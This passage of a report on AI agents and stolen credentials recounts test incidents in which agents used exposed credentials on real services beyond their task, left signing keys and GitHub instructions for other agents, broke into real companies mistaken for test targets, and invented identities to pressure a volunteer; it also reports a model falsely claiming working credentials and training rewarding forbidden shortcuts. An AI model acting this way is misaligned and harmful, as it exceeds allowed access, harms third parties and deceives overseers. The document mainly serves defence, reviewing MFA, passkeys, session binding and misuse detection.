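In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also found and used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data. They only read from the other two, neither of which contributed to the break-in. OpenAI also mentions a few more accounts that models had accessed during other tests.

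The storage account belonged to a customer of a service that OpenAI doesn't name. The agents had the account's credential by 9 July, and for the next four days they used the account to store tools, responses from other sites and additional credentials. This gave them a place to leave things for one another. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of this one account.

The number of exposed credentials may have been three. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed source identified one of the four services as Modal, which rents out computing power. Modal's technology chief said that a customer had published an application that anyone on the internet could use without logging in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's technical report also describes the application as requiring no login, and states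 that the agents used it as a relay. If this was the relay that OpenAI counted in July, the agents gained access through the lack of a login and a flaw in the customer's code, not through an exposed credential.

### When agents turned to other people's credentials

The agents in OpenAI's tests mostly strayed when they were stuck. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board where they shared credentials. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The agent that used an exposed token in May was also stuck, because its task depended on a file it couldn't get.

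Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found cases in which a model received a reward after reaching its goal through a tool or permission it wasn't supposed to use, and such behaviour became more common during one training run. Using a publicly exposed credential is a similar shortcut, and a model may treat the credential much like any other useful thing it finds online. The report doesn't give a separate figure for how often training rewarded the use of credentials.

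These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions that its coding product normally gives a model, and found that these could cut the tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. This is reassuring about customers' agents, but less so about agents run by criminals, who would leave those instructions out.

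### Credentials that agents leave for other agents

Some agents got their credentials from earlier agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a storage area inside OpenAI's network. A system uses its signing key to issue login tokens, so anyone with a copy can issue them too. The agents used the key to create an administrator token and regain access that earlier agents had first obtained by exploiting flaws.

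Agents passed credentials to other agents during a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped on 28 July 2026. AISI was running seven models on simulated networks and had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and followed these instructions.

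OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had used a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left where anyone could read it. The model was trying to check whether a system in the simulated network was fetching updates from GitHub. The task didn't require the token, and AISI considered its use unauthorised because GitHub was outside the simulation.

AISI's agents seem to have reused accounts that other agents had created, so these cases are not evidence that the agents stole people's logins. Most of the 19 actions were of other kinds. In the most serious one, an agent running Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

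When an agent leaves a credential in public for another agent, anyone else can find it too. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents posted some of the company's internal secrets publicly, apparently encrypted, for other agents to collect. The GitHub token in AISI's test was in plain text. In honeytoken experiments, strangers have tried keys within minutes of their appearing on GitHub, so an agent that stores credentials carelessly could give many unrelated attackers access to a victim's systems.

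### Real companies mistaken for test targets

Other agents used credentials on real systems because they mistook the systems for part of a simulation. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a made-up company. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. One of the made-up companies also shared its name with a real website.

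According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, this exercise tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee reach a company's database, and the expected steps included finding and using private keys. The models used roughly the expected methods, but against the wrong company. Irregular's cases are therefore weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case that agents take credentials without being asked. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were supposed to write exploits and instead went looking for the answers.

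Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations across six runs. In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional company in the test. The model took credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

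In the run where Mythos 5 had trouble registering an account, it later published a malicious software package. A security company's automated scanner installed the package, which let the model steal the company's credentials and use them to get into more of the company's systems. The model had no prior information about the company. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one, partly by reading credentials from a public debugging page.

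Anthropic says that Claude also exploited weak passwords and used only basic techniques in these incidents. Irregular similarly says that one company's website lacked several common protections and was easy for most leading models to break into.

OpenAI's models had the same problem in the same test environment. One of them mistook a real website for the simulated target, exploited a basic flaw in it, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular adds that a model, which it doesn't identify, once strayed to a different site with a similar name and obtained credentials that someone had posted publicly.

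These incidents were rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 runs, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But most runs presumably stayed inside the simulation and never came across a real credential, so these rates don't measure how likely an agent is to use a real credential once it finds one.

The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs but carried on, in two of them because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 suspected early that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic notes that this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that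 three isolated incidents can't establish that they do.

### Agents working for criminals and spies

Attackers who direct agents have mostly used them to collect new credentials. Anthropic reported an early case in November 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, including collecting credentials inside victims' systems and testing what they gave access to. People made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

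Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work. Someone therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may not be large, since an agent can usually test a login by trying it. The OpenAI agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials checked the accounts before sharing them. But it ran on a newer model in a different setting, so this one success doesn't prove that later models have stopped making false claims.

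The case most like older password attacks involved firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a company's network and the internet. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 of them, in over 55 countries, in about five weeks. The attacker got in through login pages that owners had left open to the internet, with weak or commonly used passwords and no MFA, rather than through a flaw in the firewalls. AI helped the attacker plan and write tools, but a person ran the campaign, and simple programs could have guessed the passwords years ago.

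Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* includes a later, more autonomous case from the second quarter of 2026. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes how an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents built around an AI coding chatbot. Following instructions the attacker had prepared, the agents searched for credentials and took thousands in under six hours, dealing with technical problems without an operator.

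The credentials belonged to third parties, according to ITPro, so the attacker seems to have used the first victim largely to reach others. If about a tenth of the credentials worked, as in the collections that GitGuardian tested, the attacker would have had hundreds of working credentials after an afternoon. The attacker could have used a leaked key to get into the first organisation, but the actual method is unclear.

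Google says it has not seen attackers use a system that carries out an entire attack on real targets autonomously. In this case, a person had broken in and written the instructions before the agents took over. A group with suspected links to China tried to build a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, but Google saw no sign that the group succeeded. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later came closer to full autonomy than either of these cases, although no attacker was behind it.

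Riley also reports that Google suspects another China-linked group of running open models inside cloud systems that the group had broken into. If so, the victims were paying to run the group's AI. The group could have been using the models for something other than hacking, and attackers can get this kind of access through a software flaw as easily as through a stolen key.

### The cases compared

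In the table, "already exposed" means the credential was public before the agent found it, and "newly stolen" means the agent or its operator took it during the attack.

| Case | Reported by | How autonomous the agent was | Origin of the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | Did most of the work, with people making the main decisions | Newly stolen |
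| Break-ins to more than 600 firewalls, early 2026 | Amazon | Helped a person who ran the campaign | Guessed, then newly stolen |
| Thousands of credentials taken in under six hours, second quarter of 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, described by Riley | Collected credentials without an operator after a person had broken in | Newly stolen |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Acted without human direction during a test | Already exposed, then newly stolen |
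| AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI and OpenAI | Acted without human direction during a test | Left behind by other agents |
| Irregular's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular | Acted without human direction, on orders to attack a simulated company | Guessed, already exposed and newly stolen |

### How investigators recognise an agent

Victims can easily miss an agent or mistake it for a person. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face recognised that its intruder was an agent, but that agent was unusually conspicuous, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events over a few days. The company still couldn't tell which model the agent ran on.

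On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were investigating suspicious activity on their network when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the agents' storage account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in. That overlap helped the two companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

An agent that logs in to one account with a password from an old data breach would leave far fewer traces. The service would record a successful login, but investigators would have little evidence of whether a person or an agent had made it. They often can't tell where a stolen password came from. If the agent ran on an open model, no AI company would have a record of it either. Criminals' agents may therefore already be using leaked passwords in attacks that investigators have attributed to people.

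## Defences that make stolen credentials useless

A service can make a stolen credential useless without knowing whether a person or an agent is logging in. It can cancel the credential before anyone uses it, or require something else that the thief doesn't have. The right measure depends on what the thief has stolen. For example, MFA stops most attackers who have only an old password, but not someone who has copied a session cookie.

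### Checking passwords against known leaks

Anyone with a copy of a large compilation of leaked credentials can look up a password in about a second. Defenders can do the same and cancel the password before an attacker uses it. But a service that sends its users' passwords to an outside company for checking creates a new way for those passwords to leak.

Have I Been Pwned avoids this problem by never receiving the password. The user's software hashes it and sends the site only the first five characters of the hash. Each character has 16 possible values, so the leaked passwords fall into about a million groups (16⁵). The site sends back every hash in the matching group, and the user's software looks for the full hash in that list without sending the result to the site.

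*Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019) warns that this method offers limited protection because the five characters still reveal some information. A dishonest operator could use them to rule out every password outside the group and then guess the most popular ones inside it. The paper proposes a version that gives the operator no such advantage, however many guesses they make.

Checking the password alone also can't show whose account leaked, so Google's Password Checkup extension checks the username and password together. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other. To protect the user, each request had to fit more than 50,000 possible logins, so that Google's server couldn't tell which one was being checked. To stop criminals from using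 the service to search for leaked logins, each request had to take more than a second of computing. An honest user would hardly notice the delay, but a million guesses would keep one processor busy for more than 11 days, so the researchers reasoned that a criminal would be better off finding a copy of the breached data.

People changed only about a quarter of the passwords that the extension warned them about. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones, but a strong password doesn't protect against credential stuffing if its owner reuses it on a service that leaks it.

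A service can do more than a browser extension, because it can refuse to let users continue until they choose a new password. Cloudflare offers website owners a free leak check, and when it finds a match, they can require a password reset or a second proof of identity. Few seem to do so. Radwan and Zejnilovic report that WordPress sites denied access in only 5% of login attempts with leaked passwords. The true share is probably higher, because Cloudflare seems to have counted many failed logins as successes, but the figure may still roughly indicate how few sites block such attempts outright.

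Leak checks work best against old data that circulates freely. They do little against a fresh infostealer log that a criminal has sold to one buyer, because the people who run the checks probably haven't seen it yet.

### The 2025 US rules on passwords

NIST's 2025 rules for US government logins (Temoshok and colleagues) require a service to compare every new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords. If the password is on the list, the service must reject it and explain why. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, or at least eight if the user combines it with a second proof.

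The rules also forbid services from making users change their passwords on a schedule or requiring a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. Services must force a change when there is evidence that someone else has the password. They must also allow password managers, which make it practical to have a different password for every account.

The length rule may protect better against leaked passwords than the blocklist does, judging by the University of Chicago's experience with a 12-character minimum. A 15-character minimum should exclude even more of the passwords people already use elsewhere.

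Services check a password against the blocklist only when someone sets it, so they can't catch one that leaks later. They also compare the whole password with the list, so a slightly changed version of a leaked password can pass.

NIST advises against very large blocklists because services already limit wrong guesses. That reasoning works against attackers who try common passwords on many accounts. But an attacker who has someone's leaked username and password may need only one attempt, which wouldn't trigger the limit. A short blocklist of common passwords won't include an unusual one that its owner has reused for ten years. The rule on forced changes would cover that person if the service finds out about the leak.

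### How much a second proof helps

Google and Microsoft have both measured how often a second proof of identity keeps out attackers who have a password or are trying to get it. Their studies are several years old and cover attacks by people and simple programs.

Google's *New research* (2019) reports on a year-long collaboration with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. Google's risk-based checks can ask users for extra proof of identity, and the table shows the share of attacks that two kinds of proof stopped.

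| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Questions that only the owner should be able to answer, such as where they last logged in, also stopped bots. These questions stopped as few as 10% of phishing attacks, because a fake page can ask the victim the same question. No user who relied exclusively on security keys, small devices that work much like passkeys, fell for targeted phishing during the study.

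The bots in the first column were mostly trying passwords from other companies' breaches, and a request for a code stopped them. An agent with the same list could in principle do what the targeted attackers did. Google studied criminal groups that offered to break into a single account for about $750. They wrote to the victim in the name of a relative, a colleague or an official, and if that failed they kept trying for more than a month. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced attacks like this, which must be partly because of the price, and the price largely pays for someone's time. If agents could do this work for a few dollars, many more people would be worth attacking, and the 76% would matter more than the 100%.

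Google doesn't ask for extra proof at every login, because doing so would lock out too many account owners. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address.

Microsoft's study covers accounts that organisations give to their staff and customers, which are usually worth more to a criminal. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, used reviews of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists had confirmed 15,195 break-ins to accounts without MFA and 1,525 to accounts with it. The specialists could look at only a small sample, so the researchers estimated the total number of break-ins with the formula

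total = confirmed break-ins ÷ share of all break-ins that the reviews caught.

This gave about 7.1 million break-ins without MFA and 59,000 with it. Those are 1.0071% and 0.0079% of the accounts in each group, so MFA appears to reduce the risk by 99.2%.

Much of this reduction comes from the adjustment. The researchers estimated that the reviews had caught about 0.2% of break-ins to accounts without MFA but between 2% and 3% of those to accounts with it. The two groups of accounts were of similar size, so counting only the confirmed cases would give a reduction of about 90%. If the estimated shares are off, the true figure could lie between 90% and the adjusted figure. Organisations that require MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. The study also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, which is less impressive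 than it sounds because about 99% of those without it did too.

The researchers also examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a list of stolen logins. Among these were 7,861 accounts that had MFA and where attackers had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's own app in just under 1%. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, but that figure compares failure rates. Text messages stopped about 98% of attacks, and the app stopped about 99%.

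A failure rate this low would make most of the trade in old passwords unprofitable. In the earlier invented example, a list of a million logins opened 7,000 accounts at a shop, and an agent made €19 from each, so the attacker could spend up to 13 cents per login without losing money. If every account had MFA and 1.44% of the attempts still succeeded, the attacker would get into about 100 accounts, and that limit would fall to a fifth of a cent. The study doesn't report how long attackers in 2022 kept trying after MFA had blocked them, so a more persistent agent might succeed more often.

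### Where MFA is weak or missing

Some kinds of MFA fail when a tired or deceived user completes the login for the attacker. Temoshok and colleagues describe attackers who keep sending approval requests until the victim accepts one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer allows methods in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve. The user now has to transfer a code from one device to the other, which is hard to do absent-mindedly.

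A victim can still type a code from a text message or app into a fake login page, so NIST doesn't regard these codes as resistant to phishing. Government services that ask for two proofs of identity must offer a phishing-resistant alternative, and those with the strictest security must require it.

Accounts with no MFA at all are a bigger problem. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of suppliers and other outside organisations that companies depend on. Only 23% of these organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured MFA. Half of the individual MFA problems were gone within a month, which suggests that many organisations fix some accounts quickly and leave others for a long time. They took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions.

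One forgotten account can be enough for an attacker who has its password, so fixing only some accounts reduces the risk by less than the share of accounts fixed. Customers of these organisations are also at risk. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's newest report, a share that had grown by 60% in a year.

### Passkeys

A passkey leaves nothing on the server that a thief could use to log in. The user's device creates two mathematically linked keys and keeps one private. The website stores only the other, which can check a signature but can't produce one. At each login, the website sends a random message and the device signs it with the private key, usually after the user enters a PIN or scans a face or finger. The passkey works only on the website it belongs to, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful either.

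The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the passkey standards, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its April 2026 survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had set up a passkey on at least one account and 49% used passkeys regularly where they could.

People use passkeys for only a minority of their logins. At the large services that contributed to the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), 36% of accounts had a passkey but only 26% of logins used one. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that users of the password manager Dashlane used passkeys for 28% of their logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who install a password manager are probably keener on passkeys than most, so the rates among all users may be lower.

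Workplaces show the same gap. In the FIDO Alliance's survey of 1,400 managers, 68% said their organisation had introduced passkeys for employees or was doing so, but 57% still relied mainly on logins that can be phished. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that even among security professionals, 43% log in to work with a password. That figure comes from a survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell alternatives to passwords.

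None of these percentages measures how many accounts no longer accept a password, which is what matters most when passwords leak. Most services let people add a passkey and keep the old password as a fallback. An attacker with that password can ignore the passkey, so the account is only as safe as its password and any other checks the service makes. The closest figure is from the FIDO Alliance's survey, in which 28% of organisations say their workforce no longer uses passwords.

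Few consumer services have gone that far. Muncaster mentions one exception, Japan's LY Corporation, which will make passkeys compulsory for Yahoo Japan users in spring 2027. Services are reluctant partly because people lose their devices and need another way in. But unlike earlier security measures, passkeys also appeal to services commercially, since services in the FIDO Alliance's index report that 93% of passkey login attempts succeed, compared with 63% for other methods.

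### Shorter sessions

A passkey protects the login, but the website still issues a session cookie afterwards, and malware can copy that cookie. The simplest remedy is to make the cookie expire sooner. NIST's recommended limits range from 30 days for the least sensitive government services to 12 hours for the most sensitive. The most sensitive services should also log out anyone who has been inactive for 15 minutes.

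Even under the strictest of these limits, 12 hours, a cookie stolen at a random moment works for another six hours on average. The agents that Google's investigators described in 2026 collected thousands of credentials in less time than that. An inactivity limit doesn't end a session while either the owner or the thief is using it. Much shorter limits would stop more thieves, but owners would have to log in many times a day.

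### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a newer method that Google developed with Microsoft, keeps the owner logged in while a stolen cookie expires within minutes. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that no software can reliably stop malware on a computer from copying cookies, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. DBSC is therefore designed to limit what thieves can do with a cookie after they steal it.

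When the user logs in, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of keys, as with a passkey. The private key can't leave the chip. The website stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts, for example, five minutes. When the cookie expires, the website sends a random message, the chip signs it, and the browser receives a new cookie without the user noticing. A thief using the stolen cookie on another computer can't sign the message, so they lose access when the cookie expires.

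Ackerman and colleagues report that Google has observed a "significant reduction" in session theft where it uses DBSC, but they give no figure. This makes the effect harder to judge than that of MFA, for which both Google and Microsoft published numbers.

Adoption has moved quickly on Windows. Chrome made DBSC publicly available on Windows in April 2026, and Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for business and personal Google accounts. Business administrators can't turn it off. Windows was a sensible place to start, since infostealers still infect few Apple computers.

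Other platforms are behind. Chrome is introducing DBSC gradually on Macs, and Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, found during testing that some users are in a comparison group that doesn't have it yet. According to a list in Delitz (2025), *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, last updated in October 2026, Microsoft's Edge supports DBSC, Apple has announced no plans for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a negative position. No browser on the list supports it on phones.

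Each website also has to add DBSC for itself, so protecting a Google account doesn't protect the same person's cookies at a bank or a shop. Helme describes one early adopter, the security service Report URI, which had enabled DBSC for 10% of its users. Websites can add it without much risk because a browser that doesn't support it keeps using an ordinary cookie. According to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, the same happens on a computer without secure key storage. This fallback leaves people with the oldest equipment exposed.

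DBSC still leaves the thief a few minutes. A person who buys an infostealer log is unlikely to open it in that time, but an agent connected directly to the malware could start at once. Five minutes might be enough to read some email or copy a set of files. A service can reduce the damage by requiring a fresh login before any important change, such as a new recovery address.

Malware that remains on the computer is a more serious limit, because an intruder who controls the machine can use the session from there, and the chip will keep renewing it. Some sellers of stolen profiles already had lasting access of this kind in 2020. Using it takes more effort than copying a cookie, since the attacker has to operate from each machine while it is infected and switched on, but agents could do some of that work.

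DBSC covers browser cookies, not access tokens like those that intruders stole from Salesloft Drift. Delitz lists a separate standard called DPoP that ties such tokens to a key in a similar way.

### Keys that software uses

The owners of machine credentials usually can't rely on a second proof of identity, so they have to limit how long each key works and what it can access.

The most thorough solution is to have no permanent key. A program running in a company's cloud account can request a temporary key from the provider whenever it needs one. The provider recognises the machine the program runs on and issues a key that expires after, for example, an hour. The developer therefore has no permanent key to paste into the code.

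Researchers planted keys on a web server, Docker Hub and GitHub. If those keys had expired after an hour, the ones on the web server and Docker Hub would have been useless before strangers tried them, but the ones on GitHub would still have worked. Simple programs already try keys leaked on GitHub so quickly that faster AI agents would change little there. Faster agents could make more difference inside a company's network, where an intruder who finds a temporary key has to work out what it gives access to before it expires.

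Temporary keys also make the system that issues them a more attractive target. An intruder who has a signing key like the one that agents found in OpenAI's network can create a new token whenever the old one expires.

Narrow permissions limit the damage while a stolen key still works, and they restricted one of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. But key owners often get permissions wrong, as the developer of the radio transmitter software did, and the mistakes tend to persist, as Verizon's figure of almost eight months shows. An agent can keep testing what each key allows, so a company can't count on an intruder overlooking one permission that is too broad.

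A code-sharing site can scan each upload for text that looks like a key and refuse to publish it. If the key is already public, the site can alert the provider that issued it, and the provider can cancel it without waiting for the owner. Providers hesitate to do this because cancelling a key may break the owner's software. When researchers leaked AWS keys on purpose, AWS restricted what the keys could do but did not cancel them, and in one test the restriction took hours.

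Cancelling leaked credentials automatically would achieve much more than sending warnings, since most of the credentials that Truffle Security reported still worked six months later. But automatic systems can cancel only the keys they recognise, and even the best file-searching scanner in Gorijala's study missed most of them. An AI agent working for either the owner or an intruder could find some of the keys that scanners miss.

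Honeytokens make it risky for an intruder to try the keys they find. A company puts these decoy keys where no employee or program has any reason to use them, so anyone who tries one is almost certainly an intruder or a curious insider. The experiments on public websites measured how soon strangers try a planted key, not how often one catches an intruder inside a company. Still, the agents in the recorded cases tended to collect every credential within reach and test them quickly, which honeytokens are good at revealing. The company must also react in time, because an alarm that someone reads the next morning is little use against agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face.

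### What AI providers can do

The companies that run AI models can try to stop an agent from using stolen credentials, regardless of how well the victim's accounts are protected. Anthropic has published the most detailed report on this work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company identified through automated detection and human investigation, and banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

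The researchers gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed and how much damage had occurred or could have occurred. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

How these users handled credentials gives some indication of how much the model was helping them. Credential stuffing was about as common among the lowest-risk users as among the highest-risk ones. But the highest-risk users were three to five times as likely as banned users in general to ask for help copying credentials from a computer they had broken into, or using a valid account inside a network. Only 54 of the 832 users used Claude to move from one machine to another, and they had some of the highest risk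 scores.

This suggests that providers should concentrate on what happens after the login, where agents add more than simple programs did. Misuse can be hard to recognise there, because an agent that logs in to a mailbox and searches it for invoices may be working for a thief or for the owner, and the requests can look identical. Guru and colleagues found that the number of hacking techniques a user asked about was also a poor guide to misuse. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score, but it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out one step after another by itself. Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such long autonomous sequences.

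Anthropic's most capable models also have safeguards that immediately block some requests, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. Security staff need help with many tasks that attackers also do, so Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that gives approved defenders access for this work. The company studies the hacking skills of its most capable model before releasing it widely.

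A ban removes one account, and the person behind it can open another or buy access from a reseller. If the attacker was using a stolen key, the ban applies to the key's owner. A criminal who steals the login of a defender with vetted access might also get that defender's wider permissions. AI providers therefore need MFA and device-bound sessions for their customers, particularly those they have vetted.

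None of these measures affect an attacker who runs an open model on their own computers, because the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. A skilled attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Britain's NCSC has already seen attackers use cheap open models, so commercial providers' safeguards mainly obstruct attacks that need a better model than the open ones. A passkey or a cancelled password works equally well whichever kind of model the attacker uses.

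### Where an agent's speed or patience matters

An agent is better able than a human intruder to act before a credential expires or its owner cancels it, and to make many attempts or read a lot of material with little effort. The last column is a judgment based on how each defence works, not a measurement.

| Stolen credential | Main defence | What can still go wrong | Does an agent's speed or patience change the result? |
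|---|---|---|---|
| Reused password from an old breach | Leak checks and forced resets | The service doesn't know about the leak | Hardly, because simple programs already try these passwords quickly |
| Slightly changed version of a leaked password | Long minimum length and limits on wrong guesses | The right variant is among the first few guesses | Patience helps little once the limit applies |
| Password for an account with MFA | Code or prompt on the owner's phone | The owner gives away the code or approves the request | Patience could, by making long deceptions cheap |
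| Password for an account that accepts only a passkey | Removal of the password | Weak account recovery | No, the password no longer opens anything |
| Ordinary session cookie | Shorter sessions | The thief uses the cookie before it expires | Yes, speed helps |
| Device-bound session cookie | Renewal that requires a key in the owner's computer | A few minutes of use, or malware still on the computer | Speed helps for those minutes, and patience helps if the computer stays infected |
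| Permanent API key | Scanning and automatic cancellation | Scanners miss the key, or the provider reacts slowly | Patience helps to find keys that scanners miss; speed adds little on GitHub |
| Temporary key | Expiry within an hour or so | The intruder reaches the system that issues the keys | Yes, speed helps |
| Key with narrow permissions | Limits on what the key can do | The owner has allowed more than intended | Patience helps to find the mistake, but not if there is none |
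| Keys found inside a company's network | Honeytokens among the real keys | Nobody responds to the alarm in time | Speed cuts both ways, since trying every key sets off the alarm sooner but leaves less time to respond |
| Login or key for an AI service | Misuse detection and bans | The attacker switches to an open model | Speed makes heavy use easier to notice |

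## How much agents gain from stolen credentials

An agent's speed and persistence add to the danger only where they achieve something older methods couldn't. The right baseline is therefore a credential-stuffing program and a person who exploits the accounts it opens.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides an attacker's gain from AI into three parts: a higher success rate, more attacks, and larger and better-defended targets. It measures the first two as ratios, such as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. With stolen passwords, the chance of success depends heavily on whether the owner still uses the password, which no agent can influence. The number of attacks depends more on labour, so an agent has more room to increase it.

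### The case for a large gain

Stolen data is messy, but an agent can make sense of it. For example, a language model might recognise from context that an unfamiliar web address in an infostealer log belongs to a hospital's payroll system, while someone using a text search would have to know what to look for.

A text search was enough to pick out the Snowflake logins, and ordinary software matched millions of leaked passwords to University of Chicago usernames. Having a language model read billions of rows would also cost far more than searching them. An agent is probably most useful for the few entries that remain after a search, or for systems nobody thought to search for.

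Agents can also handle many different services. Someone has to adapt a credential-stuffing program to each website, which makes small or unusual sites less attractive. An agent can work out how to use an unfamiliar login page and identify other services where a password might work.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable system, without suggesting that a credential from one service might open another. GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model tried this anyway, in roughly half of their runs judging by the paper's effect sizes. Claude and Gemini never did. The researchers link the difference to the set-up, since the Qwen model could see its whole history and GPT-4o-mini could take more steps. Almost a third of the Claude runs also ended before the model had broken into anything, mostly because of technical errors.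 The test is therefore a poor way to rank the models, but it shows that even a small model from 2024 can try reusing a password without being prompted.

The best evidence that agents gain a lot from stolen credentials concerns the work after login, which used to require a skilled person. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compiled results from a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, averaged 22 and finished the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-4o could process only a tenth as much text, which exaggerates the difference, and Anterola and colleagues caution that the simulation doesn't directly measure success in real crime. However, in the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025, an agent did most of this work against real organisations.

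An agent with these skills is just as useful to an intruder who got in through phishing or a software flaw. A stolen login therefore adds little to what the agent can do, though the agent may let criminals do much more with the login.

### The case for a small gain

Anyone can get the free lists of leaked passwords, but only a limited number of those passwords work. If ten criminals run agents on the same list, they compete for the same accounts, and an account's first break-in may lead its owner to change the password.

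Attackers have also mostly used AI for things they could already do. In Verizon's 2026 data, the typical piece of AI-assisted malware used a technique already found in 55 known examples of malware. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. But these figures measure originality, and an agent can do a lot of harm by repeating a known technique with little effort. The data also ends in autumn 2025, before the rise in agent-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported.

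Attackers may not face much competition for working passwords either. At the University of Chicago, Nisenoff and colleagues could link only 42.4% of the exact matches they found between leaked and university passwords to an apparent break-in. If agents had exploited every match, there would have been at most 2.4 times as many break-ins. That is a substantial increase, but far smaller than one might expect from the billions of leaked passwords.

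MFA is a second reason to expect a small gain, since it stopped 98.6% of attacks in which Microsoft knew the attacker had tried the right password. But a patient agent may get past it more often, and many accounts don't have it. Murray and colleagues cite MFA use of 87% at large companies but only 34% at medium-sized ones.

Strong agents may not need stolen logins at all, because they can find software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a system called TitanCA, whose agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They also give a formula for an intruder who has two ways in, which can be adapted to stolen credentials. If the chance of getting in with a stolen credential is c and the chance of getting in through a software flaw is s, the chance that at least one works is

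1 − (1 − c)(1 − s).

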